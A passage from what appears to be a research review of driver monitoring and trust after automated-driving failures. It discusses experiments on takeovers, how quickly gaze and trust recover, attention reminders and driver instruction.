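Some of the gain may be brief. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) describes how people drove over a series of takeovers that they chose to make. Average speed was lower in the second takeover than in the first, which the researchers interpret as caution. In the third and later takeovers it was 23.72 metres per second, nearly the same as the 23.66 of the first. However, that later average includes only drivers who chose to take over at least three times, and they may have been more confident to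 begin with.

Knowing which situations cause trouble is probably more useful than general wariness. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise the conditions in which a car's automation would fail, then compared these predictable failures with unpredictable ones. In the half minute before a predictable failure, the drivers changed how they monitored. They were also quicker to put their hands on the wheel and take over. Drivers without this training could also learn when to be ready by experiencing a failure and working out what caused it.

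*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of learning over days. Forty-five people in Munich drove the same simulated commute in a Level 2 car five times, with a day or two between drives. In one of two studies, the automation sometimes reached a limit and, four seconds before switching off, sounded a tone and prompted the driver to take over. The researchers also staged silent failures, during which the display still showed the automation as active.

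Nkusi and colleagues had seen two possible effects of meeting a limit. It might show drivers that the car is fallible, or it might teach them that the car always announces its limits, so that they wait for the tone. The researchers conclude that meeting limits sustained monitoring and improved how drivers intervened. That supports the first possibility, although the comparison is between two separate studies, whose participants may have differed in other ways. The benefit was also incomplete, as they call the number of critical responses to the failures alarming even though the car warned anyone who looked away for more than five seconds.

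### Readiness or knowledge of the experiment

A participant who has experienced one failure has learned about the car, but also that the experiment includes failures. Knowing this can produce excellent responses that would not occur on a real commute, where the next failure may be months away.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) illustrates the problem. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a possible collision with a motorcycle, without warning. The researchers systematically varied the motorcycle's position so that participants could not learn where to look. But participants could still learn that a collision was coming, and the researchers had told them beforehand that the system might cause one. This design suits a study of how people exercise control when automation fails, but it provides little evidence about whether a driver who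 was not expecting a collision would notice the motorcycle.

Mole and colleagues mixed their four repeated failures with 24 others that varied in severity and onset time, so that participants would not become expert at handling only a few. But every trial included a steering failure, though some were negligible, so they treat their predictions as a best case.

Drivers also become more watchful after a surprise when no automation is involved. In *Evaluation of Driver's Reaction Time Measured in Driving Simulator*, an animal ran out from behind a tree in front of 30 young drivers, who then drove on expecting another. The researchers describe them as more careful and as checking the edge of the road from the corner of the eye. This would be sensible on a country road, but in a simulator it could also come from guessing what the experiment would do next.

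To test whether drivers learn something from an automation failure that carries over to other situations, researchers would need to assign them at random to experience either a failure or the same hazard handled properly by the car. Any difference between the groups would then come from the failure and not from the fright of the hazard. All the drivers would later face one silent failure of a different kind in a different place, preferably on another day and in what looks like an unrelated study. If those who had experienced the first failure still did better, what they learned would have carried over.

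The drives would also need scenes that look suspicious but in which the car copes, such as faded lane markings that it follows correctly. Otherwise a driver who takes over at every opportunity would get a perfect score. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, handles this by combining two rates. If H is the share of failures in which the driver takes over in time, and A the share of harmless scenes in which the driver takes over anyway, then

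d′ = z(H) − z(A)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(A)]

z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the driver is better at telling failures from harmless scenes, while a lower c means only that the driver is quicker to take over in general. The numbers below are invented.

| Driver | Failures caught (H) | Needless takeovers (A) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any failure | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
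| Afterwards, more jumpy | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| Afterwards, better informed | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |

An experiment without harmless scenes would show both later drivers catching 85 percent of failures, and could not tell them apart.

Such a study would need many drivers, because each can be surprised only once. If a previous failure halved the crash rate in Victor and colleagues' event, from 28 to 14 percent, researchers would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Experimenters repeat failures, despite knowing the drawback, because they can collect far more data from each driver. Mole and colleagues got thousands of responses from 20 people in an hour each.

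### Needless takeovers and hard steering

Researchers have measured the drawbacks of alertness less often than its benefits. In 2.5 percent of Mole and colleagues' trials, the driver took over before anything had gone wrong. Each trial had only about six seconds of faultless driving before the failure, so this amounts to roughly one needless takeover every four minutes, a rate few people would accept in their own car. In Payre and colleagues' experiment, the takeovers that followed a display fault or a ransom message were also needless, because the car was driving normally.

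Needless takeovers add up because real failures are rare. The two invented drivers above catch 70 and 85 percent of failures and take over needlessly in 5 and 15 percent of harmless scenes. If a driver meets 200 suspicious but harmless scenes for every real failure, the second driver makes 20 more needless takeovers than the first and catches 0.15 more failures, or about 133 needless takeovers for each extra failure caught. That may still be worthwhile if a takeover means a hand on the wheel and a gentle correction, but it is less worthwhile if the driver brakes sharply in front of a lorry.

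Abrupt steering seems to come mainly from reacting late. According to Mole and colleagues' equation, a driver with half as much time left turns the wheel about 80 percent further. Drivers who react faster because of an earlier failure should therefore steer more gently at the next one. A driver still shaken by the earlier failure might overcorrect anyway, but none of these experiments compared the steering of drivers who had just had a scare with that of drivers who had not.

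## How long the extra monitoring lasts

Serious automation failures are rare, so a driver may go weeks or months between them. Closer watching can help with the next failure only if it lasts until then, and the evidence suggests that most drivers will have stopped. In the experiment that most directly tracked gaze after a failure, drivers went back to watching videos within minutes. Trust recovered more slowly, and in another experiment it was still below its old level when the session ended. Nobody seems to have measured how drivers watch the road weeks after a real failure.

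### The rest of the same drive

After a takeover request, drivers need up to about 15 seconds to get their eyes steadily back on the road, so extra looking after that is no longer part of taking control. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) followed this extra looking over a whole drive. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving used a simulator with Level 3 automation to drive the same 33 km of motorway three times, at about 130 km/h and for roughly 15 minutes each time. They could watch YouTube videos on a tablet while the automation was on. The researchers told them that they remained responsible for safety, but did not tell them the system's limits. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and eight times in each drive the researchers asked them over an intercom how much they trusted the system, from 1 to 7.

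The first two drives differed in risk. In the low-risk drive, the sun shone and the automation worked well. In the high-risk drive, it rained heavily, visibility was poor, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove, though everyone received the full amount.

| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
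|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of gaze on the video | 42% | 27% |

Over a 15-minute drive, a drop of 15 percentage points in gaze at the video means drivers watched it for about two and a quarter minutes less. Drivers can evidently monitor more closely, on average, for a whole drive when the reason to do so lasts that long. It is less clear which reason mattered, because the slight swerves were themselves a hint that the car was unreliable, and four of them could account for much of the rise in takeovers. Everyone also did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order works against their result, because people usually trust automation more as they use it. That is probably right for trust, but some participants may have tired of the videos by the second drive.

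The automation failed twice in the third drive, in good conditions, each time swerving the car into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. For half the participants this happened early, at 4.3 and 9.4 km, and for the other half late, at 21.6 and 26.7 km. The second early swerve began with 23.6 km left, which takes just under 11 minutes at 130 km/h, so the early group had about ten minutes without further failures in which to relax. The late group had less than three, so a recovery in gaze lasting longer than that could be observed only in the early group.

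Ebinger and colleagues calculated how the early group split their gaze between the video and the driving in each minute of the drive. Monitoring rose significantly after the failure began, then fell significantly about as quickly. By the end of the drive, participants were not watching the road significantly more than at the start. The researchers had predicted a slow decline because they thought drivers need time to work an unexpected failure into their understanding of the system.

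Trust matched that prediction better. It fell immediately after the first swerve. It had begun to rise again by the rating taken ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully over the next two ratings.

The article's conclusion states that drivers "decreased their trust and monitoring immediately" after the failure, which contradicts its own results and abstract. The error probably arose because the researchers scored monitoring as the share of gaze on the video, so a lower score meant closer monitoring. The same confusion may explain why their discussion says monitoring "continued to increase descriptively" after it had stopped changing significantly. If they meant the score, participants were still shifting their gaze back to the video, and monitoring returned to normal more gradually than the significance tests suggest.

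Even so, these drivers seem to have relaxed within a few minutes, where the learning model predicted about three quiet hours.

### How much a quick return could hide

The monitoring analysis rests on 19 people, and a failure to find a difference between the start and the end of the drive does not prove that there was none. The risk comparison allows a rough estimate of what the test could have missed. For the 33 people with gaze data in both drives, the mean change was 15.06 points and the t statistic was 5.76, so the standard deviation of the change was

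15.06 × √33 / 5.76 ≈ 15 points

With 19 people, an ordinary paired test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 0.68 standard deviations, or roughly 10 points. The change needed here was probably larger, because one-minute values vary more than averages over a whole drive and the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The study could easily have missed an after-effect two-thirds the size of the effect of rain, swerves and the threat of lost pay.

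The experiment also had no control group that completed the third drive without failures. Drivers tend to watch reliable automation less as time passes, so comparing the end of a drive with its start may hide a lasting effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers would have gone from 40 percent of gaze on the video to 55 percent over a faultless drive. If a failure left them at 40 percent in the last minute, it would still be keeping 15 percentage points of gaze away from the video, even though the start and end looked the same.

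It is hard to know what participants concluded from the failure. The researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system, so that they wouldn't treat the three drives as one long session. Drivers have no such reason to start afresh in their own car, and their distrust may carry over from one trip to the next. The two early failures also happened exactly where the car had made its first two slight swerves in the previous drive, so an observant participant may have been half expecting them.

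The timing of a failure made little difference to how far trust fell. Trust dropped by an average of 31 percent after an early failure and 35 percent after a late one. Ebinger and colleagues had expected early failures to do more damage, since drivers who have used a system for longer should find it easier to make sense of an error. They used percentages because trust had grown by the time of the late failures and so could fall further. A drop from 6 to 4 and a drop from 4.5 to 3 both count as a third. Based on the means and standard deviations, and assuming 20 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a drop about 12 percentage points smaller after a late failure to one about 19 points larger, so the experiment rules out only a very large effect of timing.

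Earlier studies of other kinds of automation disagreed about whether early or late failures reduce trust more. Ebinger and colleagues attribute this to how the researchers measured trust. A questionnaire at the end of a session gives more weight to recent events, so late failures look worse. Adding up ratings over the session makes early failures look worse, because few ratings are taken after a late failure to record the low trust.

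### Trust after a safe stop

In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues tracked trust in more detail than most studies but did not report gaze. In their first experiment, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car overtook slower traffic seven times. The researchers paused the simulation after each overtaking to give them a short trust questionnaire. For about half of the participants, the automation malfunctioned before the fourth rating, and the car gave a visual and an audible signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. A second experiment, with 47 people, left out the takeover requests and told some participants beforehand why malfunctions happen and how the car would stop.

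| Mean trust (1 to 7) | Experiment 1, malfunction | Experiment 1, no malfunction | Experiment 2, malfunction, not explained | Experiment 2, malfunction, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 5.69 | 5.33 | 5.60 | 5.75 |
| Just after | 5.06 | 5.22 | 5.13 | 5.67 |
| One rating later | 5.74 | 5.49 | 5.55 | 5.83 |
| Last rating while overtaking | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.96 | 5.90 |

Trust returned to its previous level, or very close to it, after one more successful manoeuvre. By the last rating, trust did not differ significantly between people who had experienced the malfunction and those who had not. Unlike Ebinger and colleagues' study, this experiment had control groups, but with 11 to 16 people in each group it could not have detected a small lasting difference.

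The malfunction was also mild. The car announced it and stopped safely on its own, and in the first experiment every participant had already seen one during practice. Such an event reassures drivers that the car can handle its own faults safely. The swerves in the Graz simulator gave no comparable reassurance, and drivers' trust took several ratings to recover.

In the first experiment, trust dipped after the first takeover request and then recovered. After the second, at the end of the drive, it fell in both groups and was still falling at the final rating, from 5.99 to 5.80 to 5.50 among participants who had met the malfunction and from 5.72 to 5.12 to 5.02 among the others. Kraus and colleagues describe this as a more permanent loss, but only one rating followed the last stretch of manual driving, which is too short a time to show that the loss was permanent. The repetition may have persuaded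 participants that the requests would keep coming, or they may have been tired of questionnaires by then.

Participants' gaze in these experiments may not have followed their trust. Ebinger and colleagues found that monitoring had returned to normal while trust was still rising, and drivers' trust ratings often don't match their behavior. The experiments therefore support a quick recovery of trust after a mild malfunction, but provide little direct evidence of where participants looked.

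### Later drives in the same session

*Whose Drive Is It Anyway?* (Mishler, 2019), a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, tracked trust over a longer period. In the experiment, 122 students made seven short drives in an automated car, totalling about 40 minutes. They kept their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals, as Level 2 requires. The car drove faultlessly in six drives. In the fourth, it approached a construction zone in its lane, about six seconds ahead. The car steered around the obstacle for some students, beeped to request a takeover for others, and continued towards the obstacle without warning for the rest. *The Rise, Fall, and Repair of Trust for Automated Driving Systems* (Mishler and Chen, 2020) summarises the same experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

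Only 16 of the 42 students who experienced the silent failure avoided a crash, compared with 98 percent of those who got a takeover request. After every drive, the students filled in a trust questionnaire of about two dozen items.

Trust rose over the first three drives. After the fourth, it fell in both groups that had met a problem and stayed level in the group whose car had coped. In the affected groups, it then rose slowly and levelled off over the last two drives, below its level before the event but roughly where it had been before the first drive.

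A takeover request lowered trust about as much as the silent failure did, with no significant difference between the two, although most of the students in the silent-failure group had just crashed. Mishler suggests that students who did not know why the car was handing back control may have interpreted the request as a breakdown.

This seems to conflict with the full recovery that Ebinger and colleagues found in ten minutes, since Mishler's students had three faultless drives of five or six minutes each after the failure. The results probably differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Ebinger and colleagues asked how much drivers trusted the system at that moment, while Mishler told students to rate the system across all the drives. A student could reasonably feel comfortable with the car again and still mark it down for the crash in drive four. The severity of the event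 may matter too, as the swerves in the Graz experiment were designed not to make participants crash.

The size of the lasting gap is also uncertain. Mishler compared the groups over drives four to seven together, so the low ratings straight after the event contribute to the difference. Trust had also stopped rising among the students with a faultless car, so it may have levelled off in the other groups partly because they had spent enough time in the simulator.

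The silent failure does seem to have affected how students judged later drives. Those who had experienced it rated drives five to seven as more difficult than the faultless group did, although the drives were identical. Mishler suggests that the failure had set a reference point for later ratings. Drivers who find the road more difficult might well watch it more closely, but Mishler did not track eye movements and recommends that future researchers do so.

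### Drives on different days

The Munich commuting study by Nkusi and colleagues comes closest to following gaze from day to day. Each participant made five 25-minute drives over 9 to 13 days. The 22 people in its first study had a Level 2 car that handled everything until the last few minutes of the last drive. The 23 people in its second met five announced system limits in every drive, such as certain left turns or starting from a red light.

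Nkusi and colleagues found no difference between the groups in the share of time drivers looked away from the road, which stayed around 20 percent throughout. The group with limits looked at the instrument cluster significantly more. Because the study counts the cluster as off-road and the total was the same, these drivers must have looked less at something else, either the phone and tablet or the mirrors. Nkusi and colleagues interpret the extra looks as better monitoring. But the drivers may instead have learned that the car announces its limits on that display and been watching for the message, which would help them with announced limits but hardly at all with unannounced ones.

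Over the days, the group without limits appeared to take longer looks away from the road, while the group with limits barely changed. The researchers did not test these trends statistically. In the fifth drive, the first group's looks away became shorter again, although the car had still made no errors. Nkusi and colleagues suspect that participants knew it was the last session and expected something unusual. If so, this expectation alone made them monitor the road more closely.

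Their guess was right. About 19 minutes into the last drive, the car failed to respond to a 10 km/h sign and a construction barricade in its lane, and it gave no warning. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.79 seconds from the sign to avoid a collision.

| Response to the silent failure | No earlier limits (22 people) | Announced limits in every drive (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
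| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

The group with limits reacted faster (p = 0.039). The difference in near misses could easily be due to chance with so few people. Both results are also weaker evidence of lasting effects than they seem, because the group with limits did not have to remember anything for long. These drivers had met limits on every trip, roughly once every five minutes, including on the day of the failure. Their monitoring may have stayed up because they kept meeting limits.

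Trust was already lower in the group with limits before the first drive (p = 0.017). The researchers ran the two studies in different seasons with different recruits instead of assigning people at random, and about 64 percent of the first group had been in a simulator study before, against 35 percent of the second. Differences between the participants probably explain some of the later gap in trust, and perhaps in gaze.

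Trust tended to rise during a drive and fall slightly in the one or two days before the next, and these falls got smaller over the week. It fell again after the silent failure. That failure came at the end of the fifth and final drive, so the study couldn't show whether it changed participants' later monitoring. Nkusi and colleagues list this as an open question. Moving the barricade to the second drive would have helped a lot to answer it, but participants would then have known what the study was about in every later drive.

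Studies of Level 3 cars over several days have mostly used calm takeovers. *Repeated conditionally automated driving on the road* (2023) studied takeovers and looks away from the road in 21 people, who rode for 50 minutes on each of three consecutive days along a German commuting motorway in a car that a hidden driver controlled. None of the takeovers were critical, so the study did not test how drivers behave after a frightening one. In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, people who used a Level 3 motorway system repeatedly trusted it more, felt less need to monitor it and paid less attention to the road. They also spent more time on tasks that occupied both hands. This general decline in monitoring would work against any lasting caution after a failure.

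### Weeks and months

Field studies lasting weeks show the same drift, but they don't separate drivers who have just experienced a failure from those who haven't. The most thorough is *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity. People with no experience of Level 2 systems took a Level 2 car home and commuted in it for six to eight weeks while cameras recorded them. Before and after those weeks, they drove it on two stretches of highway while a researcher on board measured their brain activity and their responses to a detection task, a standard test of how much attention a driver has to spare.

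In the first session, drivers appeared to pay more attention to the road with the automation on than when driving manually. After the weeks of commuting, their attention had fallen significantly on the simpler of the two highways, though the brain recordings did not show a decline. On their commutes, drivers set off more of the car's warnings as they gained experience, which suggests that they were supervising it less strictly. They also did more things unrelated to driving over time, but this happened in manual driving too, so growing comfort with the car or the cameras is as plausible an explanation as reliance on automation. In surveys, they reported feeling more at ease letting their minds wander.

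Strayer and colleagues nevertheless take a positive view, because drivers generally stayed engaged and used the automation less when the road was demanding. Their results are consistent with the idea that drivers are watchful when they start using a new system, much as they would be after a failure, and relax once it has worked well for long enough. However, the study was not about failures, and it does not show how drivers' attention changed the day after the car made a mistake.

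The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, ran a four-week trial with three groups of drivers. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that in two of the groups, inattentive behaviour with Volvo's Pilot Assist became more likely in the second period than in the first. Drivers in the third group used their hands and eyes for other things from the start and continued to. The researchers had not expected this and think it may reflect how much those drivers travelled on roads where the system works well. Attention reminders can alter the pattern over similar periods. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, drivers responded to alerts faster over time, even though they looked away more.

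Interviews can cover a longer period than camera recordings. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* reports interviews with 60 Australian drivers about how their habits had changed. The themes were fading driving skills, a changed sense of risk, less engagement with driving, and getting used to warnings. Over-reliance and complacency were common, but lasting caution after a failure was not a separate theme. However, people don't remember their own glances well, and a driver who stopped using the system after a bad experience might not think of that as a change in monitoring.

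Commuters in these trials must have met some failures. Super Cruise disengaged by itself about once every 21 miles in the Boston study by Gershon and colleagues. At that rate, someone who drove 20 miles each way to work, five days a week for seven weeks, with the automation on for 70 percent of the distance, would have about 47 disengagements in 980 miles of automated driving. If each one led to two minutes of closer watching, the driver would watch more closely for a little over an hour and a half of about 14 hours of automated motorway driving, or roughly a tenth. Attention could then decline from week to week even though every disengagement made the driver look up. The two minutes are an assumption, and most Super Cruise disengagements were mild, so a near miss with a lorry might lead to longer watching.

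No published field study seems to have tracked gaze for minutes, days or weeks after real failures, so nobody yet knows how long the extra monitoring lasts on the road. The Boston recordings might help, because they cover a month of each driver's trips. Researchers could extend the gaze coding from the seconds around each disengagement to the following half hour and the next few trips. They would need to compare each driver's gaze with that driver's gaze on the same stretch of road on a day without a disengagement, because construction zones and awkward bends make people look up even when the car hasn't just failed.

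Many newer cars also talk to the driver, and *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) points out that a good conversation after a driving failure could restore the driver's acceptance before the car drives any better. How long this effect would last is unknown. The paper recommends judging recovery by what drivers later delegate and monitor, because favourable ratings are weaker evidence. A driver might rate a car highly after it apologises for drifting towards a lorry, but the rating would not show whether the driver still checks the lane edges at the next roadworks.

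## Attempts to keep drivers watching after the event

Because drivers seem to stop watching closely within minutes of a failure, carmakers and researchers have looked for ways to prolong their attention or to keep them watching without a failure. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a UK government evidence review, recommends intuitive displays, feedback through more than one sense, driver monitoring and better driver education. Few experiments on such measures begin with a failure. The rest can show whether a method makes drivers watch, but give only indirect evidence about whether it would prolong the caution that follows a failure.

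### Attention reminders

Attention reminders are limited by what the car can sense. Some cars use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes. Others detect only steering wheel movement and use it as a proxy for attention.

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and colleagues there and at MIT studied a car that monitored drivers through the steering wheel. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. The car had a cabin camera, but at the time Autopilot did not use it to monitor drivers.

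Autopilot's first reminder is silent. The central screen shows a small picture of two hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light, and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver does nothing, the car adds a tone, then two tones, and finally a continuous tone while it slows down. It then locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The 14 drivers received 3,858 alerts in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. They ended 98 percent of the alerts at the silent first stage, after three seconds on average. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time in the ten seconds before these first-stage alerts, 56 percent during them and 74 percent in the ten seconds after. Most of the drop came from looking at the screen, which rose from 12 to 32 percent of the time. The alerts therefore drew drivers' eyes away from the road, much as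 the takeover requests did in Gothenburg, and drivers watched the road no more afterwards than before.

The alerts also changed over the month.

| Week | Alerts ending at the first stage, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Escalated alerts, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By week 4, first-stage alerts per mile had risen 26 percent and escalated alerts had fallen 64 percent. Both should have fallen if the drivers had simply become more attentive. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent on things unrelated to driving rose by 9 points.

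Looks to off-road places such as the lap also rose by 9 points, but looks at the screen fell by 8. The share of time spent looking at the road around alerts must therefore have stayed about the same. Drivers mainly changed where they looked when their eyes were off the road and what they did with their hands.

Drivers can produce this pattern by learning the warning's timing. The first stage is a silent flashing blue light, and drivers usually have up to about 15 seconds to respond before a tone follows. They can do something else until the light flashes, nudge the wheel and carry on, all without looking at the road. Drivers ended 14 percent of alerts by turning a small scroll wheel on the steering wheel, and 3 percent by moving the steering wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

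Suppose the light comes on after 30 seconds without movement and the driver responds three seconds later. At 110 km/h, the car travels about a kilometre between nudges. The driver never hears a tone, and the system detects no problem.

The drivers' hand movements fit this account. Drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand on the wheel in both week 1 and week 4, but in week 4 they took their hands off again about 1.1 seconds sooner after the alert ended.

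In about half of the first-stage alerts, the driver was following the rules and already had a hand on the wheel, but hadn't moved it enough for the sensor to detect. The study had no comparison group without reminders. The researchers coded behaviour only around the alerts, so they could not show how attentive drivers were during the rest of a trip. Sunglasses, darkness and other problems left about a third of the first-stage alerts without usable gaze data.

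The lockouts are even harder to generalise from, because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 and three others for the remaining four. At least five of the nine lockouts in the first week were therefore that one driver's. The researchers conclude that lockouts deter people who persistently misuse the system. That is plausible, since lockouts became rarer, but the evidence comes largely from one driver over a month. Three of the four drivers also tried to switch Autopilot back on while it was locked, so they may have missed the message or not understood it.

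A reminder that responds to where the driver is facing may work better. *Using Driver State Detection in Automated Vehicles* (Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) tested one in the Iowa simulator. The study was funded by the US Department of Transportation and by Aisin, whose camera it used. Twenty-four people, in three groups of eight, drove for about 40 minutes and answered trivia questions on a tablet while the automation was on. In one group, drivers who faced away from the road for about 30 seconds saw a "Look Forward" message on the instrument cluster, which repeated until they looked back. Another group had no reminders.

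Drivers who were reminded faced the road centre 35 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for those who were not. When the researchers blanked the screens and asked where the surrounding vehicles were, the reminded group got 80 percent of positions right and the other group 73 percent (p = 0.057). That difference is modest. Most positions were probably empty in light to moderate traffic, so a driver who had seen very little could still have scored well.

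The researchers also made the automation fail in bends. Its steering gradually worsened until the system switched off and told the driver to take over. Reminded drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner (p = 0.05), began steering sooner (p = 0.07) and strayed less from the lane centre (p = 0.03). With eight people in each group, none of these results is secure alone, but the reminded drivers did better on all three measures.

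Drivers in the third group saw "Look Forward" only if they were distracted three seconds before a takeover request. They did not steer reliably sooner than the group without reminders. Regular reminders may therefore help because of what drivers notice before the failure, which they cannot take in during a few extra seconds of warning. Gaspar and colleagues kept the reminders on for the whole drive, so nobody knows whether drivers would have kept looking up without them.

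### Reminders that come too often

Thirty seconds is a long time to look away at motorway speed, so a shorter limit seems better. *The Effects of a Driver Monitoring System on Drivers' Trust* (Vasquez, 2015) analysed a test-track experiment that compared limits of two and seven seconds, using data from a project for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

Fifty-six people supervised a prototype Level 2 car in three one-hour sessions while doing tasks on a tablet. Depending on the group, the car prompted them after two seconds of inattention, after seven seconds or not at all. In one session, the experimenter made the car drift without warning, and it left its lane in about three seconds. The prompts were off during the drift.

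| Reminder before the drift | Looked up | Took the wheel | Left the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 seconds | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| After 7 seconds | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| None | 41% | 35% | 100% |

Only the difference in looking up was statistically significant. Drivers in the seven-second group were about twice as likely to look up as drivers without reminders. Vasquez describes them as more than five times as likely, but that figure compares odds.

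The figure of 44 percent for looking up in the two-second group also seems to be an error. Vasquez's regression equation gives 56 percent, which is consistent with the test statistic. With either figure, the more frequent reminders helped less than the rarer ones.

The most likely reason is that drivers received too many prompts. Those with the two-second limit received about 223 an hour, or one every 16 seconds, compared with 64 an hour for those with the seven-second limit. About 44 percent of all prompts were false alarms, given when the driver was attentive. Some drivers stopped responding to the mild first prompt and waited for a stronger one, and a few ignored even the strongest to finish a task.

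Vasquez suggests that drivers may have got used to the prompts or relied on them to decide when to look up. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but reliance would have been especially harmful because no prompt came during the drift. Even in the best group, 85 percent of drivers left the lane, so looking up within three seconds was often not enough.

The form of a warning probably matters as well as its frequency. In another experiment in the same project, NHTSA found that the most effective ways of handing control back to the driver included a nonvisual signal. Tesla's first-stage warning is purely visual, so a driver looking at a phone would have to notice it in their peripheral vision.

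### Instruction about limits

Instruction is cheaper than a monitoring system and could have a longer effect than a single alert if drivers remembered it. A 2026 experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute tested the effect of a five-minute briefing on 55 drivers who had never used Level 2 automation.

Twenty drivers received minimal instruction, which told them that the car could steer and control its speed, but that they had to watch the road and take over after an alert. Fifteen received capability-focused instruction, which explained how the cameras detected other vehicles and why bad weather made the cameras less accurate. Another 20 received limitation-focused instruction, which emphasised the conditions in which the system might fail or warn them late.

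After a short practice drive, participants supervised an automated car for 15 minutes on a simulated motorway at about 80 km/h. The vehicle ahead then braked harder than the automation could handle, and the automated car alerted the driver to take over.

| | Minimal | Capability-focused | Limitation-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust at the start (0 to 100) | 58.5 | 50.7 | 52.3 |
| Trust after the briefing | 60.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
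| Trust after the practice drive | 68.5 | 68.0 | 70.3 |
| Trust after the takeover | 68.0 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| Median reaction time | 2.72 s | 2.14 s | 2.77 s |

Trust rose in all three groups, including the limitation-focused group, which had just heard that warnings could be late. The kind of briefing made no significant difference to the rise. Most of the increase came during the practice drive, when the car worked properly.

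The capability-focused group reacted about 0.6 seconds faster than the limitation-focused group (p = 0.015), a time in which a car travels about 14 metres at 80 km/h. They did not react reliably faster than the group with minimal instruction. They also looked at the car's displays for longer when another vehicle cut in about 12 minutes into the drive. Knowing how the system worked may have helped them interpret the displays.

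Limitation-focused instruction may have had less effect because it linked failure to conditions such as fog and heavy rain, and the simulated motorway had neither. A driver who expects trouble only in fog has no particular reason to watch closely on a clear day, even though a vehicle ahead can brake hard in any weather.

The faster reactions may have other explanations. The capability-focused group was seven years younger on average than the limitation-focused group and drove about half as far each year. The researchers did not check what participants had understood from the briefings. They also list 21 reaction times for the limitation-focused group, which had 20 members, so at least one figure may be in the wrong group.

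Drivers whose trust grew more also reported more mind-wandering (r = 0.30, or about 9 percent of the variation). Drivers who returned their gaze more consistently from the mirrors to the road reported less mind-wandering, but they did not react faster to the takeover request. The kind of instruction had no significant effect on mind-wandering or on how organised drivers' scanning was. The benefit of instruction was a faster reaction, which was measured only once, less than an hour and a half after the briefing.

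None of these drivers had experienced a failure before the takeover. Lee, Abe and colleagues (2021), in *Developing human-machine trust*, gave 56 drivers either detailed or less detailed information about a partially automated car, then exposed them in a simulator to either a system limitation or a malfunction. The drivers rated their trust six times. Trust rose with experience regardless of how detailed the information was, dropped after the failure, and recovered once the car drove without errors again.

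In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Lee (2020) presents the same experiment alongside two in which students ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Lee concludes that error-free operation can restore trust after a fault. The recovery is therefore not limited to cars, though it was a recovery of trust and not necessarily of monitoring.

Instruction can also lessen the drop in trust after a failure, as explaining malfunctions did in *The more you know*, and this may leave drivers less cautious.

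This makes it hard to decide what instruction should aim for. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, notes that studies disagree about whether knowing a system's limits changes trust in it or reliance on it, and that teaching a list of limits may not be practical. On the Swedish test track, half an hour of faultless driving seems to have outweighed a warning about the system's limits.

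### Explanations after a takeover

Drivers have a reason to listen to an explanation given after the event. In the roadworks example, the car could tell the driver that it drifted because it could no longer detect the painted lines. The driver would then know to watch the lane edges at the next roadworks and could worry less on a well-marked motorway.

Explaining the event to drivers would probably make their extra watching more accurate without making it last longer. Mishler's students, some of whom may have mistaken a takeover request for a breakdown, might have regained their trust sooner with an explanation. Regaining trust sooner would help prevent needless takeovers, but on the road drivers could also go back to their phones sooner.

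In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish explanations that justify what a car did from information about what it is about to do. They point out that most work on explanations assumes that the car perceived the road correctly. In many silent failures, the car's perception is wrong. A car that never detected a pedestrian cannot use its own records of the moment to explain why it failed to brake. It could tell the driver afterwards that it had missed something only if it had other evidence, such as the driver's sudden braking or a later review of the video.

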